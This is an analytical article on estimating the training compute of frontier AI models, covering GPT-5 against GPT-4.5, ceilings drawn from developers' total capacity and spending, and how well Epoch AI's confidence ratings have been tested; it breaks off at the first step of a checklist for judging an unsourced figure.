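A model with few active parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if the developer trains it on enough data. For any compute budget, some combination of model size and data gives the lowest prediction error. Developers often overtrain, which means using a smaller model and more data than that combination, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers.

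Suppose that the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model is about 120 tokens per active parameter. A budget of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then suit a model with 260 billion active parameters trained on 31 trillion tokens. If OpenAI kept that size but used ten times as much data, pre-training alone would take:

6 × 260 × 10⁹ × 310 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 16 times Epoch AI's median for pre-training. The larger model accounts for a factor of 2.6 and the additional tokens for a factor of 6.2, so the estimates differ mainly in the amount of data.

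310 trillion tokens is about 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but developers can reuse data. Five passes over 62 trillion different tokens would reach that total, and Epoch AI's median already implies 50 trillion in total. Whether the 310 trillion figure is plausible therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI went through its data once or several times.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same month as GPT-5, makes heavy overtraining more plausible. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for its training, and the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters. At 40% utilization, that is enough for about 100 trillion tokens in a 16-bit format or 200 trillion in an 8-bit format. These figures assume that all the chip-hours went to pre-training, so the number of tokens was lower if reinforcement learning used a large share. Overtraining a small model also takes much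 less compute, so OpenAI may not have done the same with GPT-5.

The price of GPT-5 doesn't determine its size either, since it is compatible with far more than 100 billion active parameters. Processing a million input tokens with a model that has a trillion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, at $3.20 per chip-hour and 60% utilization in an 8-bit format, this costs about $0.60. OpenAI's discounted price for GPT-5 was about the same.

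OpenAI probably had enough chips for the larger run. Pre-training at this scale would take about 175 million H100-hours in an 8-bit format, or 100,000 chips for two and a half months, and reinforcement learning might take just as long. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thought that using half of them for three months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. The overtraining case would need a fifth of the 500,000 for about five months.

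Epoch AI's lower estimate is still more likely, because the higher one requires a larger model, several times as much data and a long time on a large cluster. But the higher estimate is possible, and a symmetrical range around 5 × 10²⁵ gives it too little weight.

### What belongs in GPT-5's total?

Even OpenAI's engineers would have to decide what to count before stating a total for GPT-5's training compute. One choice is whether to include the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, including answers that the developer discards. An estimator who counts only the updates to the model will leave this compute out.

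The size of the reinforcement learning stage relative to pre-training also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Chips usually run well below their peak speed when a model generates one token at a time, as it does during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI spent 175 million H100-hours on each stage, with 8-bit utilization of 40% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would be 100% of pre-training in chip-hours but only 25% in FLOP. An estimate that puts reinforcement learning at 100% of pre-training is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the unit.

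Reporting pre-training and post-training compute separately would avoid much of this confusion. DataHub's March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database has a field for post-training compute and another for notes on how Epoch AI estimated it. When these fields are filled in, readers can compare models on pre-training compute alone.

Data written by other models causes a larger problem. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI says it developed ways to train the model with data derived from smaller models. If GPT-4o was one of them, including all of its imputed compute would raise the total for GPT-4.5 by about 15%.

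The effect would be far greater if OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to write some of GPT-5's training data. Adding GPT-4.5's 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to GPT-5's 5 × 10²⁵ would make GPT-5's total about six times as large. GPT-5 would also rank above GPT-4.5 automatically, however little compute its own training took. Counting only the operations needed to write the data would avoid this, and GPT-4.5's training would not be counted again for every model that learned from it. Epoch AI ranks the models by their final training runs only. It thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

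### How likely is it that GPT-4.5 used more?

Readers can be more confident about which model used more compute than about how much either one used. If the central estimates are 2.6 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, GPT-4.5 used about five times as much. Even if the GPT-4.5 estimate were twice the true value and the GPT-5 estimate were half the true value, GPT-4.5 would still have used more.

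If both estimates have log-normal distributions and independent errors, the probability that model A used more compute than model B is

P(A > B) = Φ( log₁₀(A / B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here A and B are the central estimates, and s_A and s_B are their standard deviations in powers of ten, calculated as log₁₀(k) / 1.645. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean.

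If the estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 has a 90% chance of being accurate within a factor of 4, there is a 79% chance that the total was below 10²⁶, which fits Epoch AI's judgment that it probably was. Under the same assumption, there is a 95% chance that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The central estimates for the two models differ by a factor of 5.1, or 0.71 in base-10 logarithms. On that scale, the standard deviation is 0.37 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for the hardware estimate of GPT-4.5. These combine to 0.42, so the difference is 1.69 standard deviations.

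| Estimate used for GPT-4.5 | Ratio to GPT-5 | Probability that GPT-4.5 used more |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 | 95% |
| Weighted average, 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 | 93% |
| Benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 58% |

Epoch AI doesn't say what probability it means by "very likely", but 58% is only slightly above even odds. The claim is reasonable only if the figure on Epoch AI's list is much too low.

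The probability that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5 also depends on the chance that GPT-5 was heavily overtrained. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it was, and that it therefore used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, accurate within a factor of 2. If it did, GPT-4.5 would have only a 14% chance of having used more. The overall probability then falls from 95% to 87%, and it would fall further if heavy overtraining were more likely.

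Transformer reports a narrower claim from Epoch AI, that GPT-5 used less compute for pre-training than GPT-4.5. This claim is safer because it avoids the uncertainty about reinforcement learning. If GPT-5's pre-training compute is estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, accurate within a factor of 3, the probability that the claim is true is above 99%. Heavy overtraining would undermine this claim too.

### When both estimates share an error

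Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel in the ratio, as they do for two models measured against the same GPT-4 figure. When the estimates share only part of their errors, with a correlation of ρ, the combined standard deviation becomes

√(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ × s_A × s_B)

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the probability from 95% to 99% with the hardware estimate, but only from 58% to 61% with the benchmark estimate. Shared errors cancel in the ratio and make it more precise, but this changes the probability little when the central estimates are nearly equal.

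The estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably share few errors, because the first depends on satellite images, dates and utilization, while the second depends on parameters, tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning. The calculation that treats their errors as independent is therefore the better guide.

Estimating both models' training compute from benchmark scores could put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so it would probably get the higher estimate. But this method would count gains from OpenAI's better post-training as additional compute only for GPT-5, so the errors might not cancel even though the method is the same for both models.

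## 2026: estimates from a company's total computing capacity

Outsiders have no chip count, token count or training cost for most of the leading closed models of 2026. They do have some company-wide totals: OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, and Anthropic had to publish its spending on compute before selling shares. These totals limit how large any one training run could have been, but to estimate a particular run, outsiders still have to guess what share of the total went into it.

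### The largest known run

In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP had no models from 2026, and eight of its 33 entries had no compute figure. In September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI can only rank training runs it has evidence about. xAI had publicized its cluster, but a larger run by a company that published nothing would be missing from the ranking. If the largest runs kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, one from July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

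Even the figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. At the launch, xAI presented Grok 4's pre-training compute as equal to that of Grok-3, which xAI had said used ten times the compute of Grok-2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Grok 4's pre-training at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not including reinforcement learning.

News reports sometimes give enough detail for a hardware count. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. If they were Nvidia GB200s, the chips that Infobae assumes for OpenAI's next run, a 16-bit format and 40% utilization give:

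100,000 chips × 105 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An 8-bit format would double this to 1.8 × 10²⁷. Both figures are well above the one for Grok 4. Infobae also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but that can't be used to check the chip count because it is what 100,000 chips would cost over 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour.

### How much capacity the developers have

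Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five developers use for research, training and serving customers. The unit is the H100-equivalent. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 because it does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The table shows the estimates for December 2025. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

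| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These ranges are much narrower than those for individual training runs. The widest, for Meta, is within a factor of 1.7 of the median. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could start from the company's disclosed power capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than the roughly ninefold growth in power, because newer chips do more operations per watt.

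The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies also use chips for other products, and Google rents some out. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) draws on company disclosures, media reports, outside analysts and Epoch AI's own research on data centres. Epoch AI combines these sources in Monte Carlo simulations and acknowledges "some guesswork" in the input ranges.

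### A ceiling on one run

Suppose OpenAI had used all of its December 2025 capacity for a single 90-day run, at 40% utilization in a 16-bit format:

1.743 million × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

In an 8-bit format, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁸. OpenAI could not have used all of its computing capacity for training without shutting down ChatGPT. Epoch AI says OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D) in 2025, so a more realistic 16-bit ceiling is 2.7 × 10²⁷.

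A ceiling can rule out very high estimates. A Speculative rating around a central estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow values up to 1.6 × 10²⁸, more than OpenAI could have reached in 90 days using every chip it had. But the ceiling gives little idea of how far below it the run was. OpenAI could have used the same R&D chips for one run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten runs a tenth that size, or mostly experiments.

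A company's total capacity sets only a loose limit on the size of a training run. The middle of Epoch AI's range for the GPT-4.5 training cluster was about 63,000 H100s. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so the run could have used anywhere from a sixth to three-fifths of it, depending on when it took place.

The ceiling also depends on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI has argued that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and projected that the largest runs would reach that length around 2027. At constant capacity, a nine-month run could use three times as much compute as a 90-day one.

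A developer that trains at only one site has a lower upper limit on training compute. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in 90 to 100 days, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster.

A company's spending gives a separate upper limit on its training compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, that would buy 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, including the compute Anthropic needed to serve its customers.

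The filing also supports Epoch AI's capacity estimate, which came out a month earlier. Running 1.19 million H100-equivalents for six months takes 5.2 billion chip-hours, which would cost $8.95 billion at $1.73 an hour. That price is plausible, but Anthropic was adding chips during those months, so it probably paid less per hour. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, so a ceiling based on the first half of the year was soon out of date.

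### What share goes into final runs?

Outsiders could use the ceiling to estimate the compute used in final training runs if they knew what share of a company's R&D compute usually went into them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for OpenAI and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

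| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's figures are for 2024, while the Chinese companies' cover a year ending in 2025. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each released model into dollars. They matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for the compute before the release.

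The article calculates uncertainty with 50,000 random draws. The 80% intervals were $1.50 to $3 for the price of a chip-hour and 15% to 35% for utilization in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, the article gives a utilization range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, so it is unclear which range the calculation used. The lower range would make reinforcement learning more expensive and raise the share spent on final runs.

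Each draw used the same price and utilization for all of a company's models, so errors in these inputs did not average out. By the square-root rule, these two inputs alone make the total cost uncertain by a factor of about 2 at the 90% level. That is close to the spread of the one interval Denain and Wu report for a share. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

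Leaving out Hailuo has a large effect, which is another reason for caution. Denain and Wu estimate that training one video model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed R&D spending covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns.

The shares also measure spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If OpenAI achieved 40% utilization in final runs and 20% in everything else, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would correspond to about 17.5% of the operations.

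### Why OpenAI's share can't confirm the size of GPT-4.5

OpenAI's $5 billion can be converted into FLOP in the usual way, at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization:

$5 billion / $2 × 3,600 × 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Taking 9.6% of this gives 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all of OpenAI's final runs. This seems to support the hardware estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, with some compute left over for smaller models.

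But the calculation is circular. Epoch AI got the 9.6% by dividing its estimate of the final runs' cost by $5 billion, so multiplying the share by $5 billion just gives back that estimate, about $480 million. Most of the estimated cost was also calculated from the same GPT-4.5 cluster inputs as the hardware estimate.

The final-run share can still be useful for a different year. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to R&D and 9.6% of that goes to final runs, the same conversion gives 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using MiniMax's 22.6% instead gives 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both figures are totals for all the year's models, so the largest single run would be smaller.

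The share may change as a company grows, and a small company's share may not apply to a leading one. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and spend less on experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### From a cluster to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A more detailed approach asks which clusters were available when training began and how large a model the developer could afford to run for customers. The leading developers had roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts each at the end of 2025. Suppose one of them used 300 megawatts for pre-training, enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In an 8-bit format, at 40% utilization, three months on the H100s gives:

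200,000 chips × 92 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, as assumed earlier for GPT-5, training a model with N active parameters takes 6 × N × 120N = 720N² operations. Setting this equal to the compute budget gives about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion tokens. If one parameter in eight is active, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total.

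The developer then has to serve this model at a reasonable speed. To generate text, the chips repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about each conversation. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 14 terabytes of memory and takes 24 milliseconds to read all of it.

Suppose the parameters fill half the memory and the racks work one after another. Each rack then adds 12 milliseconds to a pass for the parameters, and the conversation data adds another 12 in total across all racks. If each pass produces three tokens, it must finish within 37.5 milliseconds to reach 80 tokens per second. Two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the limit is two. At half a byte per parameter, half the memory of two racks holds about 28 trillion parameters.

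The 10-trillion-parameter model fits easily in memory, so chip memory and serving speed show that the run is feasible but don't determine its size. A model with the full 28 trillion parameters that memory can hold would suit a run of about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times as large. Memory was a tighter limit in 2024, when two servers of eight H100s could hold about 1.3 trillion parameters, while a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed a model with more than 4 trillion. The 2026 estimate depends only on the cluster, the training time, the utilization and the number format.

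Outsiders can check some of these assumptions better than others:

| Assumption | Value | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 1 to 2 gigawatts | OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts |
| Power used for the run | 300 megawatts | None for a particular model |
| Length of pre-training | Three months | Similar to the reported times for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Utilization | 40% | Within the usual range of 30% to 50% |
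| Number format | 8-bit | Nvidia's newer chips favour it, which is indirect evidence |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | Published experiments on much smaller models |

The last assumption affects the size of the model but not the compute estimate. The power used for the run matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic says it uses more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, so it had enough for a 300,000-chip run. That total doesn't show how many chips it used together or for how long.

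If the assumptions are right, a run of this size probably produced Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. "Probably" here applies only to matching the hypothetical run to a real model. The budget could also fit OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and informal estimates for Mythos based on Anthropic's total capacity go as low as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Reading a figure that has no range

Taken literally, 1.3 × 10²⁷ means a value between 1.25 and 1.35 × 10²⁷, a precision of about 4%. The inputs are much less precise than that. Using 300,000 Trainium2 chips instead of the H100s would change 1.3 to 1.2, as would counting three months as 90 days instead of 92. The second digit lets readers reproduce the arithmetic but doesn't indicate how accurate the estimate is.

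Readers can work out a rough range by assuming that the cluster size is accurate within a factor of 2, the run length within 1.4, the utilization within 1.3 and the effect of the number format within 1.75. The square-root rule combines these into a factor of 2.7, which gives a range of 4.8 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The bottom of this range is slightly below Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, so the estimate doesn't firmly establish that the 2026 run was larger.

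For models from a year earlier, when the largest clusters had about 100,000 H100s, the same method gives 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.6 × 10²⁶. If the method overestimates the 2026 run by the same factors, that run used between 5 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two models are a weak test, especially since their own figures are estimates, but "roughly 10²⁷, within a factor of 3" is a better reading of the 2026 estimate than 1.3 × 10²⁷.

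## How the confidence ratings are assigned and how well they have been tested

Nearly all the ranges given for training compute, such as "within a factor of 3", come from someone's judgment of the inputs rather than from a record of how far similar estimates have missed. Epoch AI publishes its rules for choosing a rating, but it does not appear to have checked how often the true values fall inside the ranges.

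### The rules for choosing a rating

To choose a rating, Epoch AI considers which inputs are uncertain and how much each one could change the result.

| What outsiders know | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the figures themselves | | Confident |
| The developer reports the chips, time, number format and utilization | | Confident |
| Only the utilization is missing | A language model, where 30% to 50% is typical | Confident |
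| Another important detail is missing | MedBERT, with an unknown number format | Likely |
| Almost every input is a plausible range | GPT-4 | Speculative |

The rule for a missing utilization figure holds up well. If the true value is between 30% and 50%, an estimator who assumes 39% is off by a factor of at most 1.3. If a run averaged only 18%, as Beam's did, the estimate would be 2.2 times too high, which is still within the error allowed for a Confident rating. The rule matters because developers rarely report utilization. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, 860 entries give the number of chips, but at most 88 give a utilization figure.

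MedBERT's rating depends on how the estimator handles the missing format, which could change the result by a factor of 4. An estimator who enters one of the two extreme values could be off by that much, which is too much for a Confident rating. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is within a factor of 2 of both extremes, so it could qualify as Confident, even though it is certainly wrong if the true value is one of the extremes.

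This kind of gap is common among leading models. Epoch AI couldn't determine the number format for many prominent recent models, according to its *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*. The effect is usually smaller than for MedBERT, because switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only doubles an H100's peak speed.

GPT-4's Speculative rating reflects the kind of evidence available more than the likely size of the error. Plausible errors in the leaked chip count, run length and utilization combine to a factor of 1.8, or about 2.7 allowing for the chance that the leak is wrong. The rating's factor of 31 is more than ten times as large. Mismatches like this will often occur because estimators have only three widths to choose from.

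### One rating for several figures

A rating reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure can be much more certain than the rating indicates. But compute is usually the least certain of the three, so readers should check the entry's notes before assuming this.

Epoch AI has rated 3,535 entries, but only 1,429 entries have a compute figure. At least 2,106 ratings therefore describe only the parameters or the data, so the share of Confident entries in the whole database does not measure how good its compute estimates are.

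### High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative

Epoch AI uses different labels on its separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and doesn't define them. It labels nine models High-precision, 14 Low-precision and ten Speculative, including the eight with no compute figure. GPT-4 has the middle label, Low-precision, although the database documentation gives it as an example of the lowest rating.

Readers can't convert one set of labels into the other. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Low-precision, but its stated range is about a factor of 3 either way, the same as for a Confident rating. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is Speculative, but Epoch AI puts the model's training compute "probably" between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range far narrower than a factor of 31. The Llama 4 Behemoth estimate is High-precision, even though Meta was still training the model when Epoch AI made it.

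The database's labels better reflect current usage. Epoch AI still used Confident, Likely and Speculative on the database's public page in late 2026, while the newest models on the separate list are from mid-2025.

### Where the 90% came from

Epoch AI originally defined the ratings in words, without numbers. In its *Epoch Database Guide* from early 2024, Confident meant that the developer or another relevant source had reported all the inputs. Likely meant that the estimator had made some assumptions but had most of the key information, and Speculative meant that several assumptions could be wrong.

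Epoch AI redefined the ratings as 90% intervals in June 2024. Its changelog doesn't mention re-rating older entries, so some may still have labels based on the earlier verbal definitions. It also doesn't cite any data behind the new ranges. The factors are half an order of magnitude apart (roughly 10^0.5, 10¹ and 10^1.5), which suggests that Epoch AI chose convenient steps on a logarithmic scale.

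The 2024 guide told reviewers to check whether values seemed reasonable, for example by asking whether a model used much more or less compute than others from the same year. This catches typing errors and misplaced exponents. It also makes true but surprising figures harder to add to the database, and it can't show whether nine in ten Confident entries are right.

Epoch AI does publish a test result for another database field. It uses a language model to sort AI models by number format, and found an error rate of 4% on a validation set of 192 models. A similar test of the compute ratings would need old estimates and later disclosures for the same models. Epoch AI may have the old estimates, because its guide described automatic monthly backups of the database. Anyone with those backups could find the models whose developers later published the details, and count how often the old range contained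 the new figure.

### Has later evidence confirmed any estimates?

xAI's Grok-2 could have been a good test case. Epoch AI estimated 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, and labelled the figure High-precision. xAI then released the model's weights in August 2025.

The weights made it possible to count parameters. In *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kimjohn counted about 270 billion, of which 115 billion are active for each token. In another thread, *What do we know about the architecture so far?*, users with the same files gave estimates of the active parameters ranging from 30 billion to 115 billion.

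An operation count also needs the number of training tokens, and European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no information about the training data. The most anyone can do is calculate how many tokens Epoch AI's estimate would require:

3.0 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 115 × 10⁹) ≈ 43 × 10¹² tokens

This is 2.8 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If xAI used the same number as Meta, Grok-2 took only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just within a factor of 3 of Epoch AI's estimate. But developers often train smaller models on more data, so 43 trillion tokens is possible. The weights also may not belong to the model Epoch AI had in mind, because Musk called the released model Grok 2.5, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*.

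Grok-2 therefore has a before value of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP but no after value. The cost estimates for OPT-175B and BLOOM were accurate to within their stated ranges, but those ranges were for dollars, not training compute.

Epoch AI's validation of benchmark imputation comes closer to testing the ratings. Five of its seven estimates were within a factor of 3 of the known compute, and all seven were within a factor of 10. We would expect this if a Likely rating is right for imputed figures. But the test doesn't rule out a Confident rating, because even if 90% of such estimates fell within a factor of 3, a sample of seven would have five or fewer in that range about 15% of the time. Four of the seven estimates are also for Llama 3 models, including two for the same model, so the test has fewer than seven independent cases.

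A proper test would need many more cases. Suppose the true values fall inside the Confident range only 70% of the time. The probability that all five cases would fall inside it is still 0.7⁵, or 17%. That probability drops below 5% only with nine cases in a row. Even with 30 cases, the measured hit rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. There are too few public cases to measure the calibration of any of the three ratings.

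### A larger test, with carbon emissions

*Hugging Carbon* describes a test on hundreds of models, although its researchers estimated training emissions rather than training compute. They sorted 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face into three tiers by how much information was available. For the test, they took models from the best-documented tier, hid some of the information and estimated the emissions again.

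| Tier | Available information | Stated error | Models in the test | Median error | 90th percentile of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions or energy, or details of the hardware and compute | ±5–15% | | | |
| 2 | Compute, but not the hardware or training time | ±40–70% | 312 | 57% | 120% |
| 3 | The number of parameters at most | ±90–150% | 123 | 99% | 192% |

The stated errors are judgments. The researchers assumed a typical error for each input, such as 10% to 25% for utilization, and combined them with the square-root rule. The listed errors give only 19% to 42% for Tier 2 and 63% to 89% for Tier 3, so the published ranges are wider than the calculation supports. In the test, the published ranges did better than the calculated ones. But they match the typical error, not a 90% interval. Half of the Tier 2 estimates were off by more than 57%.

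Percentages are a poor measure of errors this large, because an estimate can be 200% too high but never more than 100% too low. An estimate that is 100 times too low has an error of only 99%, so the published percentages don't show how far the low estimates fell short. Guessing zero for every model would give a median error of 100%, almost the same as Tier 3. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had calibrated their formulas on the well-documented models.

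They also compared their estimates with emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models, this time measuring errors as factors. About 74% were within a factor of 2 and 82% within a factor of 3. These shares leave out the 5% of models with the smallest errors and the 5% with the largest. If all of the largest errors were greater than a factor of 3, about 79% of the full set would be within that factor, which is below the 90% required for a Confident rating.

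Only some of this applies to compute. In the Tier 2 test, the researchers kept the compute figure and hid the hardware and training time, so the errors come from converting compute into energy and emissions. The Tier 3 test also hid the compute, but its errors combine those from estimating compute and those from converting it, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

*Hugging Carbon* also attributes 66% of the uncertainty in emissions to compute, but this figure mostly follows from the errors the researchers assumed, which were 30% for compute, 20% for hardware and related factors, and 10% for the electricity supply. The squares of these errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and 0.09 is 64% of their sum.

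Developers' own figures can be badly wrong. Of 338 models with disclosed emissions, the researchers discarded 46 because the values were unreliable or implausible. For example, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B had disclosed emissions of 5,380 tons, almost ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although its reported training compute was about a hundredth of GPT-3's. Epoch AI rates directly reported figures Confident because "there is little room for error". That is usually reasonable, but a reported total still needs a rough check against the model's size and data.

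The method would also work for compute. A researcher could take models with published parameters, tokens and chip-hours, hide some of those details, and ask estimators for a figure and a 90% interval. Like the validation of benchmark imputation, this would mostly test estimates for open models, so it could miss errors specific to closed ones.

### How an estimate loses its range

Articles and charts often give a compute estimate without its rating, as has happened with GPT-4. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and rates the estimate Speculative. The estimate probably started with the SemiAnalysis leak, whose sources Patel and Wong did not name.

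In April 2024, Rahman, Owen and You wrote in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that Falcon-180B, an open-weight model, had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, "or roughly ⅕ as much compute as GPT-4". They gave no range for the comparison. If the GPT-4 figure is accurate to within a factor of 2.7, Falcon-180B used between 1/15 and 1/2 as much compute as GPT-4. Under the full Speculative range, it could have used more than GPT-4.

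By December 2025, GPT-4 was being used as a unit of measurement. Lee's figure for one data centre, for example, was 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Applying the same factor of 2.7 gives a range of about 9 to 62 runs. If GPT-4's true compute was even 20% above the estimate, the figure would fall to about 19, and the headline's "more than 20" would be wrong.

Repetition can also make one source look like several. For example, the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters appears in both The Decoder's article and *GPT-4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, but both probably rely on the same leak.

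Calculated values can look like measurements when they have many digits. In its guide to the database's fields, Epoch AI lists the utilization for Llama 2 70B as 0.4191975017. Dividing 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the peak output of Meta's chips over the reported chip-hours gives exactly this value. The 8.1 × 10²³ figure lies between Epoch AI's operation count and its hardware estimate, which assumed a utilization of 0.40. The ten-digit utilization therefore depends partly on an assumed utilization.

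Confidence ratings can get lost when someone else charts the data. On its graph, Epoch AI marks models rated Speculative with a small question mark. The investment firm BOND used Epoch AI's data for a chart of training compute. In the chart's note, BOND explains what a FLOP is and which models are included, but doesn't mention the ratings.

When a compute estimate is converted into another quantity, such as emissions, its uncertainty carries over. Readers won't see that uncertainty if a news story quotes only a single figure. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 emitted the equivalent of 154,000 tons of CO₂, but warned that its figures for compute and chip-hours came largely from xAI's "often vague" public statements. If the chip-hours are accurate only within a factor of 3, the emissions could be anywhere from about 51,000 to 460,000 tons, even before allowing for errors in the assumptions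 about power use and electricity supply.

*Hugging Carbon* gives a narrower error range for its Tier 2 estimates in the main text than in an appendix. The appendix gives a 90th-percentile error of 120%, so an estimate could be 2.2 times too high. The main text gives a difference of at most "~1.2×" for 90% of these estimates, which most readers would take to mean 20%. Epoch AI's public page also leaves out a qualifier. It describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x" without the 90%, which makes the range look guaranteed when one record in ten is expected to fall outside it.

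### Judging a figure with no source

Suppose an article says that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives no source. A reader can work out a reasonable range in five steps:

1. Find the origin. Searching for the model and the exact digits leads to Epoch AI, whose list of large models gives the same figure with a Speculative label. The figure is an outside estimate, and Anthropic did not report it.

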